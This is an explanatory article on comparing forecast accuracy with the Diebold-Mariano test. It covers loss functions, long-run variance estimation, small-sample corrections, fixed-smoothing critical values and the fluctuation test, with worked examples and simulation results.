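# Comparing the accuracy of forecasting models: the Diebold-Mariano test, its critics and rank-based alternatives

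## What is being compared: forecasts, methods and models

Forecast evaluation is the part of statistics that studies how close forecasts come to what later happens. Much of it compares two or more forecasts of the same quantity, such as next quarter's inflation or tomorrow's electricity demand, to decide which one to rely on. The standard tool for comparing two forecasts is the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether they differ in accuracy. The economists Diebold and Mariano proposed it in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995).

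Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, explained the need for such a test with an example from US inflation. One series of forecasts comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, and another from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose that over some period the mean squared error (the average of the squared forecast errors) is 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bond market. Even if both sources were equally accurate in the long run, their averages over any particular stretch of quarters would almost never be the same, just as two fair coins tossed a hundred times each will seldom give the same number of heads. So the survey may be, in Diebold's words, "truly superior or merely lucky".

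### Turning errors into losses

Comparing forecasts requires a loss function, a rule that assigns a loss to each forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast). An error of 3 gives a loss of 9 under squared error and 3 under absolute error. Both functions penalize overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which does not suit every user. A hospital that orders too little vaccine, for example, is usually worse off than one that orders too much. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) lists an asymmetric alternative called linex loss, exp(αe) − αe − 1 for an error e. With α = 1, the loss is 4.39 when the outcome is 2 above the forecast and only 1.14 when it is 2 below. The Diebold-Mariano test works with both symmetric and asymmetric loss functions.

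The loss difference, written d, is the loss of forecast A minus the loss of forecast B in the same period. A positive d means B did better. With the survey as A and the bond market as B, the average d is 1.80 − 1.92 = −0.12, so the survey did better on average.

The choice of loss function can change which forecast ranks as more accurate. If forecast A misses by 2 in each of four quarters, while forecast B misses by 1 in three quarters and by 4 in the other, B has the lower mean absolute error (1.75 against 2) but A has the lower mean squared error (4 against 4.75).

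| Quarter | Error of A | Error of B | d under squared error | d under absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −12 | −2 |
| Average | | | −0.75 | 0.25 |

Squared error weights B's one large miss heavily, so A has the lower average loss, 4 against 4.75. Under absolute error, B's average loss is lower, at 1.75 against 2.

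This also happens in large samples. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and scored three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and forecast its true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Relative error, shown in the last column below, is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

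| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Each of the three forecasters comes first in one column, although two of them ignore the data, because each loss function rewards a different summary of the possible outcomes. The mean has the lowest expected squared error, and the median has the lowest expected absolute error. For a skewed quantity the two lie far apart, and in Gneiting's simulation the median was only 0.455 times the mean. When the statistician forecast the median instead, her mean absolute error fell to 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

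Someone who chooses the loss function after seeing the results can therefore sometimes choose which forecast wins. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends fixing the function before inspecting the data and telling the forecasters what it is. The same advice applies to models fitted by minimising a loss. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) criticise machine-learning researchers who train their own model on mean absolute error and its rivals on squared error, then judge them all by mean absolute error.

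### Separating skill from luck

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim assumed to be true unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. For forecasts, the null hypothesis is usually equal predictive ability, meaning that the expected loss difference is zero. The expected loss difference is the average over all the histories that the same process could have produced, of which the researcher has seen one.

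The p-value measures how badly the data fit that claim. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a test of the two inflation forecasts gave a p-value of 0.30. Then, if the survey and the bond market were equally accurate, a gap of 0.12 or more in either direction would turn up in about 30% of samples. This does not mean there is a 30% chance that the two sources are equally accurate. Nor does the p-value measure the size or importance of the gap, since a trivial difference will produce a tiny p-value given enough data, and a large difference may not when there is little data.

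Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. How much the result can be trusted depends on the test's size and power. Size is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis, and it should match the nominal level, here 5%. If the size is actually 15%, people who compare equally good forecasts will conclude that one is better three times as often as they think. Power is how often the test rejects a false null hypothesis. When power is low, a failure to reject is weak evidence that the forecasts are equally good, because the test would probably have missed a real difference.

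A further difficulty with time series is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past. For example, if forecasts of inflation over the coming year are made every quarter, the forecasts from the end of March and the end of June have nine months in common, and an oil shock in those months can cause errors in both. Forty such errors contain less information than forty independent ones. Ignoring this usually makes the average loss difference look more precise than it is, so the test rejects too often. The Diebold-Mariano statistic, which is the average loss difference divided by its standard error, therefore needs a standard error that allows for autocorrelation.

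### Making forecasts of the past

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has a record of forecasts that people really issued. A researcher with a new model has no such record and has to construct one. The usual way is a pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation, in which the researcher hides the later part of the data from the model and forecasts it as if it had not yet happened. With 120 quarters of data, two models and forecasts one quarter ahead, it might run as follows:

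1. Split the data. Quarters 1 to 80 serve for the first estimation, and quarters 81 to 120 for scoring.
2. Estimate the parameters of both models on quarters 1 to 80.
3. Forecast quarter 81 with each model.
4. Move on one quarter, re-estimate if the design calls for it, forecast quarter 82, and continue up to quarter 120.
5. Score the 40 forecasts from each model against the outcomes and average the 40 loss differences.

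The data on which a model is fitted before each forecast form the estimation window, and there are three common designs.

| Window | Quarters used to forecast quarter 81 | To forecast quarter 82 | To forecast quarter 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 1–80 | 1–81 | 1–119 |
| Rolling | 1–80 | 2–81 | 40–119 |
| Fixed | 1–80 | 1–80 | 1–80 |

An expanding window uses all the data available at the time, which helps when the series is short. A rolling window drops the oldest observations, which can help if the economy of twenty years ago no longer resembles the present one. A fixed window requires only one estimation. This matters for large machine-learning models, which, as Hewamalage and colleagues note, practitioners often update with new data but retrain only occasionally. A fixed window is easily confused with a "fixed origin", which in the forecasting literature means that all forecasts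 start from the same date. Under a fixed window, the starting date still moves forward and only the parameter estimates stay the same.

Researchers have to judge where to split the data between estimation and scoring. A later split gives better parameter estimates but leaves fewer forecasts to score. Clark and McCracken found little guidance in the literature on the best choice. In the studies they cite, the ratio of scored to estimation observations ranges from 0.05 to 10, and equal halves are fairly common. Some researchers repeat the comparison over two different periods to see whether the ranking holds.

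A pseudo-out-of-sample forecast is made after the events it predicts, so information from the scoring period can leak into the estimation. This happens, for instance, if someone rescales the series by its average over all 120 quarters before splitting it. Statistical offices also revise their figures, sometimes for years, so today's value for quarter 80 may differ from the one a forecaster would have had at the time. Diebold points out that an accurate replay needs the data as they stood at each date, and that most such exercises don't use such data. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), an exception, uses the figures available at the time to compare machine-learning models with the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to slack in the economy. It then compares each model's errors with those the same model makes on revised data.

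### Three questions behind one average

The same average loss difference can serve as evidence on three separate questions, and the answers need not agree.

*Were these recorded forecasts equally accurate?* This question is about the forecasts themselves, which may come from a survey, a market, an expert's judgement or a company's secret model. The researcher needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. Diebold and Mariano designed their test to answer this question, and the comparison of the survey with the bond market is an example.

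A forecasting method is a model together with the way it is estimated, including the estimation window. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that a forecaster choosing between two options for future use should compare methods, because a good model with badly estimated parameters produces bad forecasts. As well as comparing average accuracy, they ask whether anything known today helps predict which method will be more accurate next.

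*Is this model closer to the truth at its ideal parameter values?* Ideal values are those the estimates would converge to with unlimited data, so this question is about the model alone, without estimation error. It is the natural question for an economist who wants to know whether unemployment, for example, contains any information about future inflation.

The second and third questions can have different answers. Suppose that inflation misses the central bank's target by 0.1 points on average, plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. The small model always forecasts a miss of zero. The large model forecasts the average miss over the last R quarters. The models are nested, since the small one is the large one with its parameter set to zero. With the parameter at its true value of 0.1, the large model has an expected squared error of 1.00. The small model's is 1.01, because leaving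 out the 0.1 adds its square, 0.01. So the large model is closer to the truth. But an average over 50 quarters has a variance of 1/50, or 0.02, which raises the large model's expected squared error to 1.02. With 50 quarters of data, the small model therefore forecasts better. The two methods are equally accurate with 100 quarters, and with 200 the large model is better, with an expected squared error of 1.005.

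If the true average miss is zero, the two models are identical at their ideal values and so equally accurate. Yet when estimated from 50 quarters, the large one still forecasts worse, 1.02 against 1.00. Giacomini and White use cases like this to argue that tests that compare models at their ideal values can mislead someone choosing a forecast. They accept that such tests are justified for finding the model that better approximates the process behind the data.

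Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, sort the existing tests by this distinction. One group takes the observed forecasts as given and so evaluates the whole method, including estimation. The other corrects for estimation error in order to evaluate the model, which requires knowing the model, the estimator and the length of the estimation sample. Outsiders don't have this information for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where even the participants' names are generally unknown. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga propose a test meant to compare the underlying models without it.

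Much of the dispute over the Diebold-Mariano test is about whether a researcher wants to compare forecasts, methods or models. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that the test was not originally meant for comparing models, although people have widely used it that way. Diebold objects to that use and prefers to compare models on the full sample. He kept this view in the journal version, Diebold (2015).

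The other source of disagreement is the number of models. A study of Canadian data, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), is typical of current practice. At each forecast horizon, it takes whichever of two traditional time-series models had the lower error and tests it against each of four machine-learning models. The usual p-value assumes a single pair chosen in advance, but this study runs four tests per horizon and picks the benchmark for its low error. Even among ten equally good models, one will have the lowest average loss, and the gap between it and a typical other model will tend to be larger than the gap between two models picked beforehand.

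## Computing the Diebold-Mariano test for two forecasts

Diebold and Mariano (1991) set out the test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, a discussion paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which Diebold was visiting that summer. *Econometrica* rejected the paper after a long delay. By Diebold's account, the referee wrote only a quarter of a page and was bewildered that anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published the paper in 1995 and reprinted it in 2002 as one of the ten most influential articles of the journal's first twenty years.

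Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, credit earlier tests for comparing forecasts to Granger and Newbold and to Meese and Rogoff. Diebold and Mariano's test is much more general. It works with many loss functions and allows forecast errors to be biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated between the two forecasts. This last correlation matters because two forecasters of the same quarter's inflation will usually both miss in the same direction after an oil shock. Diebold and Mariano (1995) illustrate the test on exchange-rate forecasts and add sign and rank tests that are exact in small samples.

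### The mean loss difference and its standard error

Suppose two sources have each issued T forecasts, which gives T loss differences with a mean of d̄. The test statistic is this mean divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V / T)

V is the long-run variance, and it comes from the ordinary rule for the variance of a sum, which is the sum of all the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Write g(0) for the variance of the loss differences and g(j) for the covariance between loss differences j periods apart, called the autocovariance at lag j. A series of T observations has T − 1 pairs of neighbours, T − 2 pairs two periods apart, and so on. The variance of the mean is therefore

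(1/T) × [g(0) + 2(1 − 1/T) g(1) + 2(1 − 2/T) g(2) + …]

When T is large, the factors (1 − 1/T), (1 − 2/T) and so on are close to 1 at every lag where the autocovariance is not negligible. This leaves V / T, with V = g(0) + 2g(1) + 2g(2) + …

V equals the variance of the loss differences if they are uncorrelated and is larger if they are positively correlated. Diebold and Lopez point out that the correction can be substantial even when the correlation is weak, because the autocovariances add up. A correlation of only 0.1 at each of the first five lags doubles V, since 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 2, which makes the standard error 41% larger.

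If the mean, variance and autocovariances of the loss differences are constant over time, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples under the null hypothesis of equal predictive ability. A two-sided test at the 5% level then rejects the null when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A large positive value favours forecast B.

Diebold calls the procedure "almost embarrassingly" simple, because any regression program can do it. The program regresses the loss differences on only a constant. The least-squares estimate of that constant is the mean, d̄, because the mean minimises the sum of squared deviations. The t-statistic on the constant is the Diebold-Mariano statistic, as long as the program uses a standard error that is robust to autocorrelation. Such standard errors are called HAC, for "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent".

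The regression form also makes the test easy to extend. Someone who suspects that one forecast does better in recessions can add a variable equal to 1 in recession quarters and 0 otherwise. The constant then measures the average loss difference outside recessions, and the coefficient on the new variable measures how much that difference changes in a recession.

### One step ahead, by hand

Take ten loss differences from one-step-ahead forecasts:

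1.2, 0.8, −0.4, 0.5, 1.0, 0.6, −0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5

The ten loss differentials sum to 5, so their mean is 0.5 and forecast B did better on average. Their squared deviations from the mean sum to 2.46, which gives a variance of 2.46 / 10 = 0.246. The original test makes no correction for autocorrelation in one-step forecasts (explained below), so the long-run variance V is also 0.246. The standard error is √(0.246 / 10) = 0.157, and the statistic is 0.5 / 0.157 = 3.19. This exceeds the two-sided 5% critical value of 1.96, so the test rejects equal predictive ability.

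An ordinary regression program would give 3.02 instead, because it divides the sum of squares by 9 rather than 10 to correct for estimating the mean from the same data. It would also use Student's t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. The 5% critical value is then 2.26, which leads to the same conclusion here.

### Several steps ahead

The number of periods between making a forecast and the date it refers to is the forecast horizon, h. When h is greater than 1, consecutive forecasts overlap, like the yearly inflation forecasts in the previous section, so even the best possible forecasts have correlated errors. With quarterly forecasts two steps ahead, the overlap looks like this:

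| Forecast made at the end of | Quarter it refers to | Quarters whose surprises enter the error |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Quarter 2 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Quarter 3 | 5 | 4 and 5 |

When forecasts look two quarters ahead, the errors of neighbouring forecasts share one quarter's surprises, while the errors of forecasts made in quarters 1 and 3 share none. In general, if a forecaster makes the best use of all available information, h-step-ahead forecast errors are correlated only up to lag h − 1.

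Diebold and Mariano based their estimate of V on this result. They add the autocovariances up to lag h − 1, all with full weight, and drop the rest:

V = g(0) + 2[g(1) + g(2) + … + g(h − 1)]

With h = 1 there are no autocovariances to add, which is why the one-step example used the plain variance.

To see what the extra terms do, we can reorder the same ten numbers so that high values tend to follow high values, and suppose they come from two-step forecasts.

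| Forecast | d | Deviation from 0.5 | Deviation squared | Deviation × next deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 9 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
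| 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.09 | |
| Sum | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.46 | 1.46 |

The mean and variance are the same as before. The first autocovariance is 1.46 / 10 = 0.146, so V = 0.246 + 2 × 0.146 = 0.538, more than twice the plain variance. The standard error rises to 0.232 and the statistic falls to 2.16, which is still slightly above 1.96.

The cut-off at h − 1 assumes that the forecasts are the best possible, and few are. In *ForeComp*, a paper about software for these tests, Shin and Schor (2026) list three reasons why the serial correlation may last longer: the forecasts are poor, the models behind them are wrong, or re-estimating the parameters adds dependence. Periods of high and low volatility can have the same effect, since large errors then come in clusters. Diebold and Lopez note that the loss differences may also have less serial correlation than the errors, because a shock that raises both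 forecasts' losses by the same amount cancels out.

### The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction

In a small sample the estimate of V tends to be too low. The formula measures deviations from the sample mean, which by construction lies in the middle of the data, whereas the true mean may not. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed two corrections in 1997. They multiply the statistic by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

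and they take the critical value from Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

If the loss differences are uncorrelated, the expression inside the square root is the average estimate of V divided by the true V. For h = 1 it is (T − 1)/T, the adjustment that turned 3.19 into 3.02. For ten forecasts two steps ahead it is (10 + 1 − 4 + 0.2)/10 = 0.72, so the estimate is on average 28% too low.

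In the two-step example, the correction multiplies 2.16 by √0.72 = 0.849, which gives 1.83. The critical value is now 2.26, so the test no longer rejects. Either change alone would have reversed the conclusion. The correction shrinks the statistic by 15% with 10 forecasts, but by less than 1% with 200 forecasts two steps ahead.

### Negative variances

A worse problem is that the original estimate of V can be negative. If we treat the ten loss differences, in the order first given, as coming from three-step forecasts, the autocovariances at lags 1 and 2 are −0.052 and −0.111, so V = 0.246 − 0.104 − 0.222 = −0.080. The test statistic is then undefined, because a negative number has no real square root.

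This can happen because the deviations from the sample mean sum to zero, so the sample variance plus twice the sum of all the sample autocovariances is exactly zero in every data set. If the sum stops at a shorter lag, the total can be positive or negative.

Diebold and Mariano knew that the estimate of the long-run variance could be negative but thought this would be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, point out that this impression came from simulations of forecasts no more than two steps ahead. They simulated 10,000 samples for each of many combinations of sample size and horizon. The table gives the percentage of samples with a negative estimate when the two forecasts were equally accurate and their errors had no autocorrelation.

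| Horizon | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 4 steps | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 steps | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

In the extreme case of eight forecasts six steps ahead, the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold factor implies that the estimate of V averages only 9% of the true value. Negative estimates were less frequent when the errors were autocorrelated, but with strong autocorrelation they still occurred in 12% of samples of 16 forecasts six steps ahead.

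Samples this small are common in economics. Harvey and colleagues cite four published studies that applied the test to fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six steps or more, and two others that reported negative variance estimates. They also ran simulations based on a study that used quarterly data to forecast euro-area inflation one, two and three years ahead. About 15% of the simulated variance estimates were negative at two years (8 steps, 25 forecasts), and about 33% at three years (12 steps, 21 forecasts).

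Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate of V as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test always rejects. Harvey and colleagues found that this rule made a test with a nominal level of 10% reject a true null hypothesis in up to 47% of samples. Never rejecting when the estimate is negative kept the rate at or below about 16%, but the test then often missed real differences. For forecasts several steps ahead, the best method was to estimate V with the weighted periodogram described below, which cannot give a negative value. For one-step forecasts, where the original estimate cannot be negative, Harvey and colleagues recommend the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version.

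### Bartlett weights and the bandwidth

Another way to keep V positive is to give the autocovariances less weight as the lag gets longer. With Bartlett weights, the autocovariance at lag j receives a weight of 1 − j/M up to lag M and zero after that:

V = g(0) + 2[(1 − 1/M) g(1) + (1 − 2/M) g(2) + …]

M is the bandwidth. For M = 3 the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the example that gave −0.080 now gives 0.103. Some programs take M as input, and others take the number of lags with nonzero weight, which is M − 1.

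The estimate can no longer be negative, but it can be too small. Setting M = 2 halves the weight on the one important autocovariance in the reordered two-step example, so V falls from 0.538 to 0.392 and the statistic rises from 2.16 to 2.53. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, a test that used Bartlett weights on the first h − 1 lags rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 47% of samples at a nominal level of 10%. The rate was this high when the samples were tiny, the horizon was long and the errors were strongly autocorrelated.

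A larger bandwidth gives short lags almost their full weight and also picks up correlation beyond h − 1. But it makes the estimate noisier, because the estimate depends on more autocovariances and a short series contains little information about distant ones. Rules of thumb for M differ widely. Newey and West's 1994 rule is 4(T/100)^(2/9), and Lazarus and colleagues proposed 1.3√T in 2018, both rounded up.

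| Number of forecasts | M under the 1994 rule | M under the 2018 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 9 |
| 75 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 42 |

The 2018 rule is designed for a good balance between size and power rather than for the most accurate estimate of V. It works only with larger critical values.

### Why some critical values are wider

The critical value of 1.96 would be right if V were known. In practice the researcher estimates V, and an estimate that is too low inflates the statistic. The usual large-sample argument avoids this problem by assuming that the bandwidth becomes a negligible share of the sample as the sample grows, so that the estimate converges to the true value. With 40 forecasts and a bandwidth of 9, that share is 22.5%, which is not negligible.

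Fixed-smoothing methods instead hold the share constant in the calculation. The estimate of V then stays noisy however large the sample, and the distribution with which the statistic is compared allows for that noise. This distribution has fatter tails than the normal, so the critical values are larger. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence (2024)* describes this as a better approximation to how the statistic behaves in finite samples. Student's t distribution similarly allows for the noise in an ordinary estimated variance.

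For Bartlett weights the approach is called fixed-b, where b = M/T. Kiefer and Vogelsang worked out an approximate critical value for a two-sided 5% test:

1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, give the example of 128 forecasts and a bandwidth of 5, where b is 0.039 and the critical value is 2.08 instead of the normal 1.96. For 40 forecasts and a bandwidth of 9, the critical value is 2.64. For the ten two-step loss differences, the 2018 rule gives a bandwidth of 5, so b is 0.5. The statistic of 2.37 exceeds the normal critical value but not the fixed-b critical value of 3.48.

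Three other methods arrive at wider critical values by estimating V, or avoiding it, in a different way.

The *weighted periodogram*, which Coroneo and Iacone recommend alongside fixed-b, averages the strength of slow cycles in the loss differences, using cycles that fit into the sample once, twice and so on up to m times. Positive autocorrelation appears over a whole sample as slow cycles, so their average strength estimates V. The estimate cannot be negative because each strength is a squared quantity. Each cycle contributes two pieces of information about V, so the critical value comes from a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. A common choice for m is the cube root of T, rounded down. For 40 forecasts, m is 3 and the critical value is 2.45.

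The *equal-weighted cosine* estimator applies the same idea with B cosine waves, each contributing one degree of freedom. The usual B is 0.4 × T^(2/3), rounded down. For 40 forecasts, B is 4 and the critical value is 2.78.

The *Ibragimov-Müller test* cuts the sample into q consecutive blocks and runs an ordinary t-test on the q block averages. It assumes the blocks are long enough for their averages to be roughly independent. In the reordered example, five blocks of two have averages of 0.7, 1.1, 0.55, −0.15 and 0.3. Their mean is again 0.5 and the statistic is 2.40. This is below the critical value of 2.78 with four degrees of freedom, so this test does not reject either.

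A larger b, or a smaller m, B or q, raises the critical value, which brings the test's size closer to the nominal level but lowers its power.

### Simulated rejection rates

Shin and Schor compared most of these versions in simulations. They used the two forecasters from the inflation-target example in the previous section, one predicting zero and the other a recent average. They set the true mean so that both had equal expected squared error, so the rejection rates should be close to 5%, and drew 5,000 samples for each setting. The table gives the rejection rates for the harder of their two designs, in which the loss differences stay correlated well beyond lag h − 1. The rates are averaged over four lengths of the averaging window.

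| Version | 75 forecasts, h = 1 | 75, h = 3 | 75, h = 12 | 1,000 forecasts, h = 1 | 1,000, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (lags up to h − 1, normal) | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Bartlett, 1994 bandwidth, normal | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Bartlett, 2018 bandwidth, normal | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
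| Bartlett, 2018 bandwidth, fixed-b | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Equal-weighted cosine | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Ibragimov-Müller, five blocks | 5.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The over-rejection is worst at long horizons. With 75 forecasts twelve steps ahead, the original test rejects three times as often as it should, and the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction removes only about half of the excess. The two rows for the 2018 bandwidth use the same statistic with different critical values. In the smaller sample, the rejection rate is about 10 to 12% with the normal critical value and about 5% with the fixed-b value. So a researcher who picks a large bandwidth in a regression program and uses the normal p-value may do worse than with a small bandwidth.

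The original test sometimes did better than the fixed-smoothing methods. In the other design, where the correlation does stop at lag h − 1, the original test rejected in 4.9% of samples with 1,000 one-step forecasts, compared with 6.8% for the fixed-b version and 9.6% for the five-block version. In the smaller sample, the fixed-b version again rejected in close to 5% of samples at every horizon.

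Shin and Schor also measured power, and in their designs the fixed-b version's better size did not reduce it. They adjusted every test to reject a true null hypothesis exactly 5% of the time, and gave the averaging forecaster too short a window, which made its forecasts worse than always predicting zero. With 75 one-step forecasts, the fixed-b version detected the difference in 12.7% of samples and the original in 8.6%. With 1,000 forecasts, the figures were 80.6% and 75.1%.

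Harvey and colleagues found that the weighted periodogram had clearly lower power for one-step forecasts with uncorrelated errors. With 16 forecasts, its adjusted power was 66%, compared with 82% for the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version. Their samples were much smaller and had no autocorrelation, so estimating it only adds noise. Which result applies to a given study depends mainly on whether its loss differences are autocorrelated.

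### Professional forecasters against no change

A comparison by Shin and Schor shows how much the choice of version of the test can matter. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' prediction of US output growth in the current quarter with a "no change" forecast, which repeats the last known growth rate. They used squared-error loss over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. A positive statistic means that the survey did better. The critical values in the table follow from the formulas above.

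| Version | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Bartlett, 1994 bandwidth, normal | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Bartlett, 2018 bandwidth, fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Equal-weighted cosine | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Weighted periodogram | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Ibragimov-Müller, five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

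The original test gives a p-value of about 0.005 and the cosine version about 0.14 on the same 40 numbers. The two Bartlett versions have almost identical statistics, but only one rejects equal accuracy, because their critical values differ.

Shin and Schor suggest that the standard tests reject equal accuracy here because they reject too often in small samples, and they recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results. Their simulations don't quite establish this for the original test, which had about the right size at one step ahead. Better evidence comes from allowing for autocorrelation, which the original one-step formula leaves out. Doing so raises the estimate of V by about 55% and lowers the statistic from 2.79 to 2.24. If the autocorrelation is real, 2.79 overstates the evidence, but if it arose by chance in these 40 quarters, the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version is the better test,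 and it rejects equal accuracy.

The four non-rejections also do not show that the survey was no better than assuming no change. All but the cosine version would reject at the 10% level, and power is likely to be low with 40 forecasts, since it was around 10% with 75 in the simulations. Coroneo and Iacone, who first compared the survey with a no-change forecast using fixed-smoothing methods, concluded that part of its apparent advantage was spurious, especially in this most recent decade. It would be safer to call that part "not established". Shin and Schor replicated the comparison over the full period from 1987 to 2016. For current-quarter output growth, the original test gave a statistic of 4.85, the fixed-b version 4.47 and the weighted periodogram version 5.21, so with 120 quarters all three reject by a wide margin.

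The choice of bandwidth can also decide the result. Shin and Schor ran the fixed-b test on the 40 quarters with every bandwidth in a range, and it rejected only for M = 1, 2 and 3. At M = 4, the bandwidth under the 1994 rule, the statistic of 2.24 is just below the fixed-b critical value of 2.26. A researcher who tries several bandwidths and reports one at which the test rejects makes the same mistake as one who picks the loss function after seeing the scores. It is safer to fix the rule in advance and show how the result changes with other bandwidths. Sometimes it hardly changes, as with the survey's forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead. For the decade 1987 to 1996, the fixed-b test rejected at every bandwidth, while for the following decade it rejected only at M = 1, which ignores autocorrelation.

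## Checking the loss differences before trusting the test

The Diebold-Mariano test rests on a single assumption about the loss differences, which Diebold states in three parts:

1. The expected loss difference is the same in every period.
2. The covariance between two loss differences depends on the number of periods between them, not on the date.
3. The variance is finite and greater than zero.

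The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that the loss differences are covariance stationary, meaning that their mean and variance stay constant over time and the covariance between two of them depends only on the time between them. The variance must also be positive, which excludes two forecasts whose losses always match, because the statistic would then be zero divided by zero.

Strictly, the test also needs the autocovariances to fade fast enough to add up to a finite number, because that sum gives the long-run variance V. Some series satisfy all three parts and still fail this requirement.

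Diebold accepts that no economic series meets the assumption exactly and defends it as a useful approximation. Forecasters try to remove predictable patterns from their errors, so good forecasts should leave little for the loss differences to inherit. Even when the losses of both forecasts drift, the drift may be common to both. He gives an example with two equations, where L is the loss of each forecast in period t:

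L₁ₜ = xₜ + ε₁ₜ

L₂ₜ = xₜ + ε₂ₜ

Here x is a disturbance that wanders without returning to any fixed level, while ε₁ and ε₂ are stationary. Neither loss is stationary, but the loss difference, ε₁ₜ − ε₂ₜ, is stationary.

But the disturbance has to enter both losses with the same weight. If the second loss were 1.2xₜ + ε₂ₜ, the difference would contain −0.2xₜ and would wander too.

Diebold recommends checking the assumption by plotting the loss differences, looking at their autocorrelations, and testing for trends, structural breaks and unit roots (a shock to a series with a unit root has a permanent effect). A break does not always violate the assumption. If the economy switches between expansion and recession with stable probabilities, the loss differences can change level at each switch and still be stationary over the long run.

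The main warning signs on the plot are a lasting change of level, long stretches on one side of zero, and a few spikes much larger than the other values.

### When the better forecast changes

Suppose forecast A is better in the first half of the sample and forecast B is better by the same amount in the second half. The average loss difference is then zero, and the Diebold-Mariano test will usually not reject equal accuracy, even though the forecasts differed in accuracy in both halves.

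Giacomini and Rossi proposed a remedy in 2010, the fluctuation test. Its null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate at every date, not just on average. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a window of m consecutive loss differences.
2. Slide the window through the sample one period at a time, and at each position multiply the window's average by √m and divide by √V, with V estimated from the whole sample.
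3. Compare the largest absolute value with a critical value.

The critical value is larger than 1.96 because the test uses the most extreme statistic from many windows. At the 5% level it is 3.01 if the window covers 30% of the sample and 2.78 if it covers half. A plot of the statistic over time, with the critical values as horizontal lines, shows when each forecast was ahead.

If 120 monthly loss differences have a mean of +1 in the first 60 months and −1 in the last 60, with independent noise of variance 1, their overall average is about zero. The variance over the whole sample is 2, half from the noise and half from the shift in the mean. A 36-month window inside either half gives a statistic of about √36 × 1 / √2 = 4.24 in absolute value, so the fluctuation test rejects equal accuracy.

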